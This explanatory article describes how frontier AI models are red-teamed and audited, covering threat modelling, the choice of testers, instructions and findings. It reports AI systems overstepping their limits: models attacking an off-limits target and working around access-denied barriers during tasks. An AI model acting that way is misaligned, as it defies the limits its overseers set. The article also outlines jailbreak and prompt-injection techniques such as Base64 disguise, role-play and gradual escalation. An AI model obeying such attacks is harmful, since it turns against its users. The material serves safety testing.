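# Manual red teaming and voluntary audits of frontier AI models

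## What is being tested, and why people search it by hand

In manual red teaming, people deliberately try to make an AI model fail. They write inputs by hand, read the outputs, and adjust their approach in response. Companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, do this before release, while they can still fix the problems they find. Many also invite outsiders to check a model, largely on terms the company sets, and people often call these checks voluntary audits. Both inform the decision to release a model, but each can cover only a small fraction of what the model might do.

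### The model and the product around it

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, audio or the results of software tools, and produces an output. Customers rarely use a model on its own. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the model from the system, which combines one or more models with data, hardware, software and an interface. The system also includes safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop harmful use or behaviour. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Others are outside it, such as filters on inputs and outputs, or monitoring that lets the company close an abuser's account.

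The distinction matters because two products can share a model and behave differently. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's filters block requests for exploit code and most biology research tasks, and an older Claude model answers instead. A tester who asks Fable for an exploit may therefore get the older model's response. Safeguards also change between versions. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. A test result is hard to interpret unless it records which model was tested and which safeguards were on.

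*What is red teaming?*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes an early example at Microsoft. After learning of OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 in October 2022, Microsoft gathered more than 20 specialists in law, policy, security and engineering to probe the raw model, without Microsoft's safeguards. Later, more than 50 people tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use GPT-4, in weekly rounds with the safeguards on. They started with a list of risks from the raw model and still found new ones.

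Developers now often report the two questions separately. Anthropic did so in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the report it published with the models. The card gives results on what the model can do in cybersecurity, then the results of red teaming the safeguards meant to contain that ability. Anthropic judged those safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

### Why nobody can test everything

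The set of all inputs a model could receive is its input space, and a short calculation gives a feel for its size. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and consider only prompts of exactly 50 tokens, roughly two sentences of English. Each position can hold any of 10⁵ tokens, so the number of possible prompts is

(10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰.

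A machine that had tried a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ of them, a negligible fraction of all possible prompts.

Ruling out gibberish, which makes up almost all of these prompts, doesn't help much. If only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be 10⁵⁰ prompts. Testers also can't simply discard everything that looks like gibberish. People testing GPT-4 discovered that it could read and write Base64, which encodes text as what looks like a random string of characters. Base64 is now a routine disguise for requests that a model would refuse in plain English.

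Fifty tokens is also very short. Fable 5.2 accepts up to a million (The News, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*), and the same arithmetic gives 10 to the power of five million possible prompts. Images and tool results add still more possible inputs. A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so even one prompt can need several attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings like this, where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use.

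Every tester therefore chooses which inputs to try, even if not consciously. Readers can learn almost nothing about coverage from the number of prompts a team tried, whether 10,000 or ten million, until the team explains how it picked them. In practice, testers rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for which part of the input space to try first.

### Red teaming, benchmarks and audits

Ahmad and colleagues divide red teaming into manual, automated, and mixed methods. In manual red teaming, people write the prompts and assess the outputs. In automated red teaming, an AI model or a set of templates generates the prompts, and software may also grade the outputs. Mixed methods combine the two, usually by having people write a few good attacks and using software to generate many more from them.

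Much of the search is for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Looking for them requires only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs, although deeper access can reveal things that black-box testing can't. Testers also find some faults without attacking the model, by using the product much as a customer would.

A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. For example, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results from the data and testing company Scale AI on 1,849 prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) gave a violating answer in 44% of cases. The rate was below 16% for every closed frontier model tested, and below 1% for the best two. These figures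 are comparable because every model faced the same prompts, but they don't cover requests that nobody thought to include.

Red teamers can adapt to the model they are testing, which Bengio and colleagues consider the method's main advantage over benchmarks. But the results are hard to reproduce because they depend on who is on the team, what instructions the team gets, how many rounds it runs and what tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues also warn that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low.

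Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests each new model with benchmarks built from attacks found in open red-teaming competitions, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking the safeguards against chemical misuse on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attack has to be discovered before a benchmark can include it, so a low rate mostly shows resistance to the kinds of attack that people or machines have already found.

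An audit checks the facts against a claim or a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding version, in which outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an auditor might check whether a company tested its safeguards as its own policy requires, and would need internal records to do so. A red teamer could break the same safeguards without seeing the policy.

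Much of what is called voluntary auditing falls short of this. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers who give more access typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Most of this work would be more accurately called "evaluation by invited outsiders". Such evaluations can be very useful. The UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation METR were among the outside bodies that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. But the public can know that capable outsiders examined a model without knowing what standard they held it to, or whether they had one.

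### Where the practice came from

The term "red team" comes from US military simulations during the Cold War. In the early 1960s, in exercises including some at the RAND Corporation, a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Computer security specialists later used the term for people who attack an organisation's networks at its request and report how they got in. AI developers use it more broadly, for testers who look for dangerous advice, biased answers and strange behaviour as well as ways to break in.

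OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL-E 2 in early 2022. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company's earliest red teaming as mainly manual. In August 2022 it began recruiting testers for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. It recruited 41 researchers and professionals from fields including nuclear risk, economics and education. During 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months. Its staff first had to teach the experts how to jailbreak a model, since knowing about pathogens and knowing how to get past a refusal are separate skills. Anthropic's account of that work, in the Frontier Model Forum brief, called red teaming "more art than science".

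President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". The order added that such testing often happens under controlled conditions, with the developers taking part. The flaws it listed included discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the potential for misuse. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the definition matches how developers use the term. It is broad enough to cover both an afternoon's session with company staff and a six-month campaign with outside specialists, so readers learn very little from a bare statement that a company "red teamed" its model.

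### What people still add

Automated red teaming is nearly as old as manual red teaming. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind used one language model to question another, Gopher, and collected roughly 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies. The argument for automation has always been that it takes fewer resources. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), manual testing takes skilled people, planning and a lot of time, which makes it hard to repeat often or at scale.

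Automated attackers have improved. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) covers a trial by the security firm Dreadnode, in which one person described goals in plain language and an AI agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. Across 68 harmful goals, 85% of the attacks succeeded. The speed is more informative than the success rate, because Llama Scout is a mid-sized open model from April 2025 and its failures are weak evidence about current frontier models.

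OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, mainly through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, email or file that the target will read while it works. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a rerun of an earlier contest in which human red teamers had attacked GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the humans found one in 13%.

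This large gap suggests that people are now the weaker tool for finding an attack that achieves a stated goal, at least on prompt injection. But the contest gave both sides their environments and goals in advance, so somebody had already decided what would count as a failure. Much of the value people still add comes from making that decision.

For example, red teamers talking with the voice feature of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. An automated attacker is rewarded for producing failures that its designers have described, and they could easily overlook a fault like this one. Once people had reported it, OpenAI could build an automated test for it.

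Inventing new attacks is a less secure human advantage. An early version of GPT-Red came up with an attack that OpenAI's researchers had not seen before, which inserts false notes into the target's record of its own reasoning. Outside researchers arrived at a very similar attack around the same time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026). The same article says that GPT-Red struggles with images and with attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, and that people still find attacks it misses. These look more like gaps in one tool than limits of automation. Dreadnode's agent succeeded every time with Crescendo, a technique that escalates gradually over a conversation, though against a much weaker target. However, the model running an automated attack sometimes refuses to take part because the tester's goal looks harmful.

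Expert judgement is harder to replace. Software can detect fairly well whether a model refused, but it takes someone who knows the field to judge whether a laboratory protocol would work or whether a piece of code would do real damage. Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model as attackers would use it, as an agent that writes and runs code, and then having cybersecurity experts judge whether what it built is dangerous. OpenAI had scientists assess the biology protocols that its o1 models produced. This advantage may shrink too. Ahmad and colleagues point out that as models improve, people need to know more to judge how risky an output is, so fewer of them will be qualified.

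People are also needed where no good benchmark exists yet, typically because a model has gained a new ability or a new way of interacting with users. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations carry out red teaming, called this the "cold-start", meaning a domain with no data, experience or template, where human experts have to write the first examples. In OpenAI's work on DALL-E 3, open-ended testing by people exposed gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the testers' and turned the result into automated tests. It now does something similar with GPT-Red, giving it an attack that a person invented and asking for every variation.

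Companies are still paying for human testing. In July 2026, Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance to bring in universities, researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). In October, Gray Swan relaunched its public contest with $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). But human hours remain scarce and expensive compared with machine attempts, which makes it more important to use them well. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that knowing where human testing is most needed would be very useful.

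## Deciding where to look

A testing campaign usually starts from a worry that is too broad to test, such as "the model might help someone build a biological weapon". Developers narrow it through threat modelling, which Ahmad and colleagues describe as a structured process for identifying, analysing and prioritising a system's potential risks and vulnerabilities. At OpenAI, staff choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early test results and know what the new model should be better at. They also consider which content rules have caused trouble before and what people will use the product for. Outside testers can then add areas or make the existing ones more specific.

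Ideally, each area gets a starting hypothesis about what the harm would be, who would suffer it, and who or what would cause it. For the worry above, the hypothesis might be that one person with some biology training causes a disease outbreak among the general public, after using the model to work out why an experiment with a known pathogen keeps failing. From this, testers know how much expertise to pretend to have, that the conversation should run over many turns, and that troubleshooting advice matters more than textbook facts.

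### From questions to test plans

Ahmad and colleagues list more than a dozen areas of testing, each with motivating questions. In natural science, they ask where the model's abilities change the risk by making something faster, cheaper, more accurate or less dependent on expertise. Testing this requires a baseline. For example, a tester might ask the model to diagnose a failed experiment, then see how far they get with a search engine instead. The researchers also ask where the model's limitations could be dangerous if people relied on it. To test that, a tester has to act like a trusting user, ask for laboratory safety advice, and look for confident mistakes.

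In cybersecurity, the 2024 questions were whether the model could help find and exploit vulnerabilities or write targeted phishing emails. The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is much more specific and covers three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each one, OpenAI assesses whether the model reduces the skill, time, money or effort an attacker needs to discover a flaw, build a reliable exploit, chain the steps together and sustain the intrusion. Testers can design tasks around each of these steps. OpenAI also notes that a user can split a harmful project into individually permissible requests across sessions and accounts, so some tests should consist entirely of such requests.

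The self-harm question is whether the model refuses to give answers that enable self-harm. Testing only for refusals leads to a thin plan, because someone in distress may never ask for anything a model should refuse. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader approach by Microsoft's red team. Its testers held long conversations as a user who had lost a loved one, a user seeking mental health advice, and a user who expressed an intent to self-harm. The team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines that give examples of acceptable and risky replies for each scenario and rank the possible harms by severity.

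Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers routinely don't state explicitly who poses the risk they are testing for, which makes results hard to interpret or compare. The type of attacker matters because a model that gives a specialist little help could still be very useful to a novice. Zhang proposes specifying six attributes of the attacker before testing starts: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

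Assumptions about the attacker also determine what counts as a serious finding. OpenAI's main biological threat model, for example, involves a novice pursuing a known pathogen. The company expects such a person to need repeated, tailored help, so it worries less about a single bad answer getting past one safeguard. If that is right, testers should spend their time on sustained conversations. But if a single answer could remove a novice's main obstacle, testers who followed this plan would underrate the most important failures.

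### How three developers organise the search

Microsoft's red team breaks every attack into five parts: the system under test, the actor, the tactics and techniques, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. Suppose an assistant (the system) summarises a user's email. A scammer (the actor) sends a message containing hidden instructions (the technique). The assistant can't reliably tell the user's data from its own instructions (the weakness), so it shows the user a malicious link, which could install malware (the impact).

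Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with impact, even though it comes last in the scheme, and working backwards, because this is more likely to turn up findings tied to real-world harm. In one operation they started from the possibility of automated scams. They jailbroke a language model, gave it persuasion techniques, and connected it to off-the-shelf speech software so that it could talk to a victim. Testing the chat window alone would not have shown how easily these parts could be combined. They also recommend trying simple attacks first, because real attackers seldom use mathematically optimised ones.

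Anthropic relies more on outside specialists. Its *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes Policy Vulnerability Testing, in which experts probe a topic from the company's usage policy in depth. Anthropic worked with Thorn on child safety, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on election integrity, and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism on radicalisation. It runs a separate programme for national security risks. In both programmes, experts first describe a threat and probe for it informally, then standardise the prompts that work.

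These methods suit different jobs. Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, and using the same scheme for all of them lets it compare an email assistant with an image generator. Anthropic's method allows deeper testing of subjects where its own staff may not recognise a coded phrase or a new tactic. OpenAI's list of questions is the broadest and probably the easiest for another organisation to copy. None of the three accounts explains how the company divides testers' hours among areas.

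### Six heuristics and their blind spots

Threat modelling tends to produce more hypotheses than a team can test. Six heuristics for choosing among them recur in what developers publish.

Known failures are the easiest place to start. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retried jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models, along with systematic variations on them. On a benchmark of real software flaws, neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor the variations led to a qualifying exploit. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it then added defences. A retest catches old faults that come back, and anyone can repeat it. Like any benchmark, it provides much less information about new attacks, especially if the developer has trained the model on the old ones.

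Jumps in capability are another natural target. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. After such a jump, old assurances about cyber misuse are out of date. Testers can also use a model's capabilities to decide what to skip. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small model may be unable to read Base64, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time. Even improvements can create weaknesses. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones followed instructions better, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. Testers who focus on capability can miss the risk from an unremarkable model in a sensitive job. A model that is harmless as a creative writing aid could do serious damage when used to summarise patient records.

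New input types and tools deserve attention because old safeguards may not work on them. Microsoft found that one model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when testers wrote the instructions across an image. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) documents the best-known example, the voice imitation mentioned earlier. In one recording, the model bursts out "No!" and then continues its sentence in a voice like the tester's. Such cases were rare. In response, OpenAI trained the model to use preset voices and added a classifier that monitors the model's speech and cuts it off if the voice doesn't match. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, but it also raised some false alarms.

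Testers who focus on what is new about AI systems can also overlook the ordinary software in them. While examining an AI video-processing service, Microsoft's team found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a standard video tool, which they would have missed if they had only prompted the model. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious file to exploit the outdated copy and reach internal systems.

The boundaries in a developer's written policies are useful places to test because the developer has already said what should happen on each side. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, suggest using companies' acceptable use policies as a starting point for defining harm. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, but to name Abraham Lincoln when someone recited his famous words. Correct refusals rose from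 83% in an early version to 98% in the released version, and correct compliance rose from 70% to 83%. Testers can write pairs of prompts on either side of such a boundary to catch needless refusals as well as unsafe answers. Anthropic lets Claude Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, which gives testers another clear boundary to test.

Policies have gaps, though, and when no rule applies, staff have to decide whether an output is a fault. That is harder than recognising a breach of a clear rule, such as when testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators got past a ban on sexual images with "visual synonyms", which describe something that looks like the banned content without naming it. Verma and colleagues separate risks that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private data, from those that people dispute. On disputed topics, testing borderline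 cases under a policy shows whether the model follows the developer's view, which may not be right.

Teams that prioritise by severity put more effort into rare disasters. For Astra, OpenAI prioritised jailbreaks that an attacker could reuse broadly, but still included narrower failures that would enable an important step towards severe harm. Anthropic and partner organisations have drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Focusing on severity seems sensible when one successful attack could do enormous damage, but nobody can observe how bad most of these disasters would be, so the ratings rest on expert judgement. OpenAI brought 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders together for two days to help define its next biological threat models. A team that looks only at the worst cases will also neglect moderate harms that happen every day.

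Testing for expected use corrects some of this. In a test that involved no attacker, Microsoft's team asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without stating their gender. The team generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand to look for bias. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when someone works to extract it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

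The weakness of this heuristic is that developers must guess who their users will be or rely on records of existing users. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that most of its red teaming was in English and typically from the perspective of people in the United States. It had begun to address this in a project with Singaporean partners that covered Tamil, Mandarin and Malay as well as English.

### What developers prioritise in 2026

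OpenAI now puts cybersecurity first. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra opens with the finding that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, the first OpenAI model to do so. The overview then covers resistance to jailbreaks, the model's own misbehaviour, and its conduct when browsing or handling workplace tasks. It also includes high-risk conversations and protections for under-18s. Anthropic reports a similar mix. It sets its cyber safeguards partly according to each model's capabilities, and separately tests compliance with its usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity. For Claude Sonnet 5, it also updated its tests on tracking and surveillance to reflect changes in how people misuse models.

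Many of these subjects are old. OpenAI had already prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4. The larger change is that developers now spend much more effort on harm that a model might cause without any malicious user. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which difficult hacking exercises played a central part, OpenAI placed an off-limits target next to exercises of the same kind. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting and without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

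That result is encouraging, but OpenAI acknowledges that it is narrow, since it covers only two planted services in one type of exercise. In another test, models doing office work ran into barriers such as access-denied errors. Astra tried to get around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Office work therefore looks like the better setting to test next.

### Dividing 200 hours

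Suppose a team has 200 tester-hours for a new voice feature. It reserves 50 for exploration without an assigned topic, because every heuristic above works only if somebody has already thought of the problem. That share is a judgement call. The team divides the other 150 hours among six areas, most of which also appear in the red teaming that OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes for a newer family of voice models.

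The team scores each area from 1 to 5 for how likely the feature is to fail and how severe a failure would be, then multiplies the two numbers. The scores here are invented. They add up to 50, so each point gets three hours.

| Area | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Hours | Hours after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and voice cloning | 3 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 30 |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 5 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
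| Self-harm | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Scams and manipulation | 2 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 20 |
| Sexual content | 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 15 |
| Identifying speakers or guessing their traits | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | | | 50 | 150 | 150 |

Now suppose the team wrongly assumed that a user who grew too attached to the voice would suffer little harm, and an outside psychologist persuades it to raise the severity of emotional reliance to 4. The area's score doubles to 20, the total rises to 60, and each point is now worth 2.5 hours. Emotional reliance gets 50 hours instead of 30, and every other area loses a sixth of its time.

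If a fault turns up at random about once every 25 hours of testing in that area, the original plan has roughly a 30% chance of missing it. The twenty extra hours in the corrected plan reduce that chance to about 14%.

The arithmetic is crude, because a severity of 4 isn't literally twice as bad as a 2. The first plan treats emotional reliance and self-harm as equally urgent only because 5 × 2 and 2 × 5 both equal 10. A team might reasonably set a minimum number of hours for any area where a failure could kill someone, and move hours away from areas that a good automated test already covers.

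Likelihood estimates should also change once testing starts. OpenAI's testers first tried GPT-Live without any safety training, then ran two more rounds as the safeguards improved. The early findings led the company to focus its fixes on areas such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, while the model already complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation. If the team in this example saw the same pattern and cut its likelihood estimate for impersonation from 3 to 1, the time allotted to that area would drop from 30 hours to about 12.

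That would be reasonable given the evidence, but risky. GPT-4o imitated its users only rarely, so a short first round could easily have missed the problem. The 50 unassigned hours give testers another chance to come across a fault like that, and the team keeps those hours even if it has scored the six areas badly.

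## Choosing testers and running the sessions

A team that has set aside 36 hours to test voice cloning still has to choose the testers. A fraud investigator and a machine-learning engineer would use the time very differently, and their findings would also depend on which version of the model they get and what the team asks them to look for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the choice of testers and instructions can affect which risks a team covers at all.

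### Who does the testing

Company staff usually test a model first. Ahmad and colleagues note that staff can test a model that is too secret to share. But Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) point out in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most employee red teamers have limited knowledge of linguistics, history, law or ethics. They recommend teams that also include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the subject being tested.

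Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, can supply many more attempts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large exercises, in which 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models between November 2021 and June 2022. Each worker chatted with an assistant, usually for no more than four turns, and at each turn picked the more harmful of two possible answers. Showing two answers gave workers twice as many chances to catch a bad one, and Anthropic used their choices to train safer models. Workers then rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by those ratings about 35% of attacks worked.

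The exercise compared three sizes of model and four approaches to safety. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, at least on an automated harmlessness score, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. The most resistant type generated 16 answers and displayed only the two scored least harmful, although it often stayed harmless by being evasive.

The workers searched less widely than one might expect from 38,961 attacks. About 50 people made roughly 80% of them. Anthropic paid most workers for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some of them reused a single template with small changes. Nobody tried to get malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. When Anthropic's staff probed the models informally, they succeeded by asking the model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack that was missing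 from the data.

Only a specialist can recognise some faults. Ganguli and colleagues couldn't tell whether their workers knew enough chemistry to judge an answer about making drugs. But experts may be poor attackers. Anthropic had to teach biosecurity specialists how to jailbreak a model. Specialist firms and academic groups can supply people who know how to attack models. Ahmad and colleagues warn that outside experts often have research or business interests, so early access can give them an unfair advantage. If an unpublished jailbreak leaked, it could also help people misuse the model.

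Opening sessions to the public brings in the most testers. More than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 (Park, Barreto and colleagues, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, 2026). Organisers of such an event have less control over what people try.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Suh, 2025) distinguishes testers by pay structure, the expertise they need and relationship with the organiser. Developers could usefully publish all three, since each may affect the results. A tester paid a fixed fee per conversation has a reason to hurry, and a contractor who hopes for repeat business may have a reason to go easy on the client.

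### Which version they test

Testers work on either the finished product or a snapshot, a version of the model saved during development. Ahmad and colleagues set out four options.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot without safeguards | What the model can do at an early stage, in time to influence later training | Harder to use, and may understate what the finished model can do |
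| Snapshot with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals work, and what abilities later training has added | Less protected than the product that customers will get |
| Unreleased system with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether some of the outer safeguards, such as filters, also work | May lack the monitoring and account enforcement of the real product |
| Released product | How everything works together, including tools and enforcement | Users already have it |

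None of these options gives testers the complete product early enough for developers to fix it before release. Developers can partly address this by testing several versions in turn, as OpenAI did with GPT-Live.

The best version of a model to test depends on the question. To find out whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, testers want a version that refuses as little as possible, because a refusal can hide an ability. The least-trained version isn't necessarily the best choice, because a model that hasn't yet been trained to be a useful assistant may give poor answers to questions the finished version could handle well. To find out whether the safeguards work, testers need a version as close as possible to the released product.

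Results also go out of date when the model changes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares two versions of xAI's Grok by counting universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that work across many requests. An expert-guided search found ten for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had a similar or greater number in the other four domains. Retesting only biology would have given a much too favourable view of the update.

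### What the instructions ask for

OpenAI's instructions to testers may cover the model and its existing safeguards, how to use the interface, the priority risks and how to record results. OpenAI often lets testers choose what to try in exploratory work, but it may specify the subjects and the threat model in advance for more structured work.

In its 2022 instructions, Anthropic told workers to "make the AI behave badly", offered a few sample topics, and let each worker decide what counted as harmful. Ganguli and colleagues considered mentioning attacks that involve code, but left them out to encourage creativity. They admitted that they didn't know how to balance guidance with creativity.

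*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tried the opposite approach on an unnamed proprietary model. Software generated a separate brief for each conversation, specifying which rule the tester should get the model to break, how hard to push and what kind of user to imitate. The tester chose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the brief also named a demographic group, such as Black women. In January 2024, 225 testers spent 1,614 hours producing 8,360 conversations, or roughly 12 minutes per conversation. The conversations averaged about 16 turns.

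Weidinger and colleagues grouped conversations from STAR, Anthropic's exercise and DEF CON by subject, and the comparison doesn't support the idea that open instructions produce broader coverage. STAR's testers concentrated on race, gender and medicine, as their briefs had told them to. Testers in the two open exercises also clustered, in areas that the organisers hadn't particularly asked for. Anthropic's workers often sought help with malicious acts or asked for explicit stories, while people at DEF CON went after passwords and personal data. The comparison is limited because the three exercises used different models and different people.

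The same analysis included conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30% of these involved advice and recommendations, the largest group, compared with fewer than 1% of the red-team conversations. Differences in writing style can affect this kind of grouping and may explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that all three exercises neglected a common type of model failure. A developer could check its own coverage by comparing its testers' conversations with user complaints.

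STAR also tested whether testers should belong to the group that an attack targets. It assigned half of these attacks to members of the targeted group and half to other people. Members got the model to break the targeted rule in 26% of conversations and non-members in 29%, a difference small enough to be chance. Group membership mattered more when people judged the results. Members said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for non-members. Most of this difference came from hate speech, where the figures were 50% and 41%. On this evidence, a team with few members of a targeted group should ask them to judge conversations before asking them to write attacks.

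Because STAR's software varied race and gender systematically, the researchers could also examine combinations of the two. No single race or gender stood out, but the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testing race and gender separately would have missed this. But four racial groups and two genders make eight combinations, and each needs enough conversations for a reliable result. Long briefs are also hard to keep in mind and may keep experts from following their own hunches.

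*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording of red-teaming instructions matters. The researchers first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's from 2022, into 45 versions. An AI attacker followed each version against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in total.

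Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). More specific instructions also sometimes lowered the success rate. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, it fell from 13.9% when the instructions named physical harm in general to 5.3% when they named one severe example. Changing the subject named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

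People may not react to wording as an AI attacker does. The results on examples and definitions are also shaky, because the 45 versions come from only five original texts, which differ in other ways. The researchers did see the same patterns when they used a frontier model as the attacker and as the target. They argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions behind it. That seems right, and it applies to human testers too. A developer that fears helping attackers could publish a summary of the instructions, covering their scope, their length and whether they included examples.

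### From first prompt to written record

The interface also affects what testers do. An API lets them run many variations quickly by sending prompts from software, but using it takes some technical skill. The consumer product shows them what users will see. A purpose-built testing platform can display several answers side by side and collect data in a consistent format, though Ahmad and colleagues note that an ordinary chat window encourages more exploration than a form that limits people to set tasks.

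A session usually starts with exploration. Suppose a tester plays a customer asking a shopping assistant about supplements for an elderly parent. The first dozen answers are sensible. Then the customer mentions being short of money, and the assistant recommends a herbal product instead of a prescribed medicine.

The tester has found an anomaly but doesn't yet know what caused it. It could be the mention of money, the parent's age, something earlier in the conversation, or chance. To find out, the tester opens new conversations and changes one thing at a time, for example by leaving out the money. Each version needs several tries because the answers vary. If the assistant gives the dangerous advice in seven out of ten conversations that mention money and in one out of ten that don't, the money probably matters. Stopping too early can miss a fault, since one that occurs one time in five has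 about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in five tries.

The tester should also keep the conversation going. The assistant might correct itself when the customer asks whether the product is safe, or it might make things worse by suggesting a dose. Some faults only show up after many turns, so an exercise like Anthropic's, in which most conversations ended within four turns, is likely to miss them.

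Finally, the tester writes up the finding so that someone else can reproduce it. Practitioners told Park and colleagues that they wanted to replay a successful attack after a fix, under the same conditions. Combining OpenAI's guidance to testers, the recommendations of Park and colleagues, and the points above about versions and repeats, a usable record contains:

- the full conversation, including any files and tool results
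- the exact version of the model, its settings, and which safeguards were on
- the tester's instructions and relevant expertise
- what the tester was trying to do, and what kind of fault appeared
- how serious the tester thinks it is, and why
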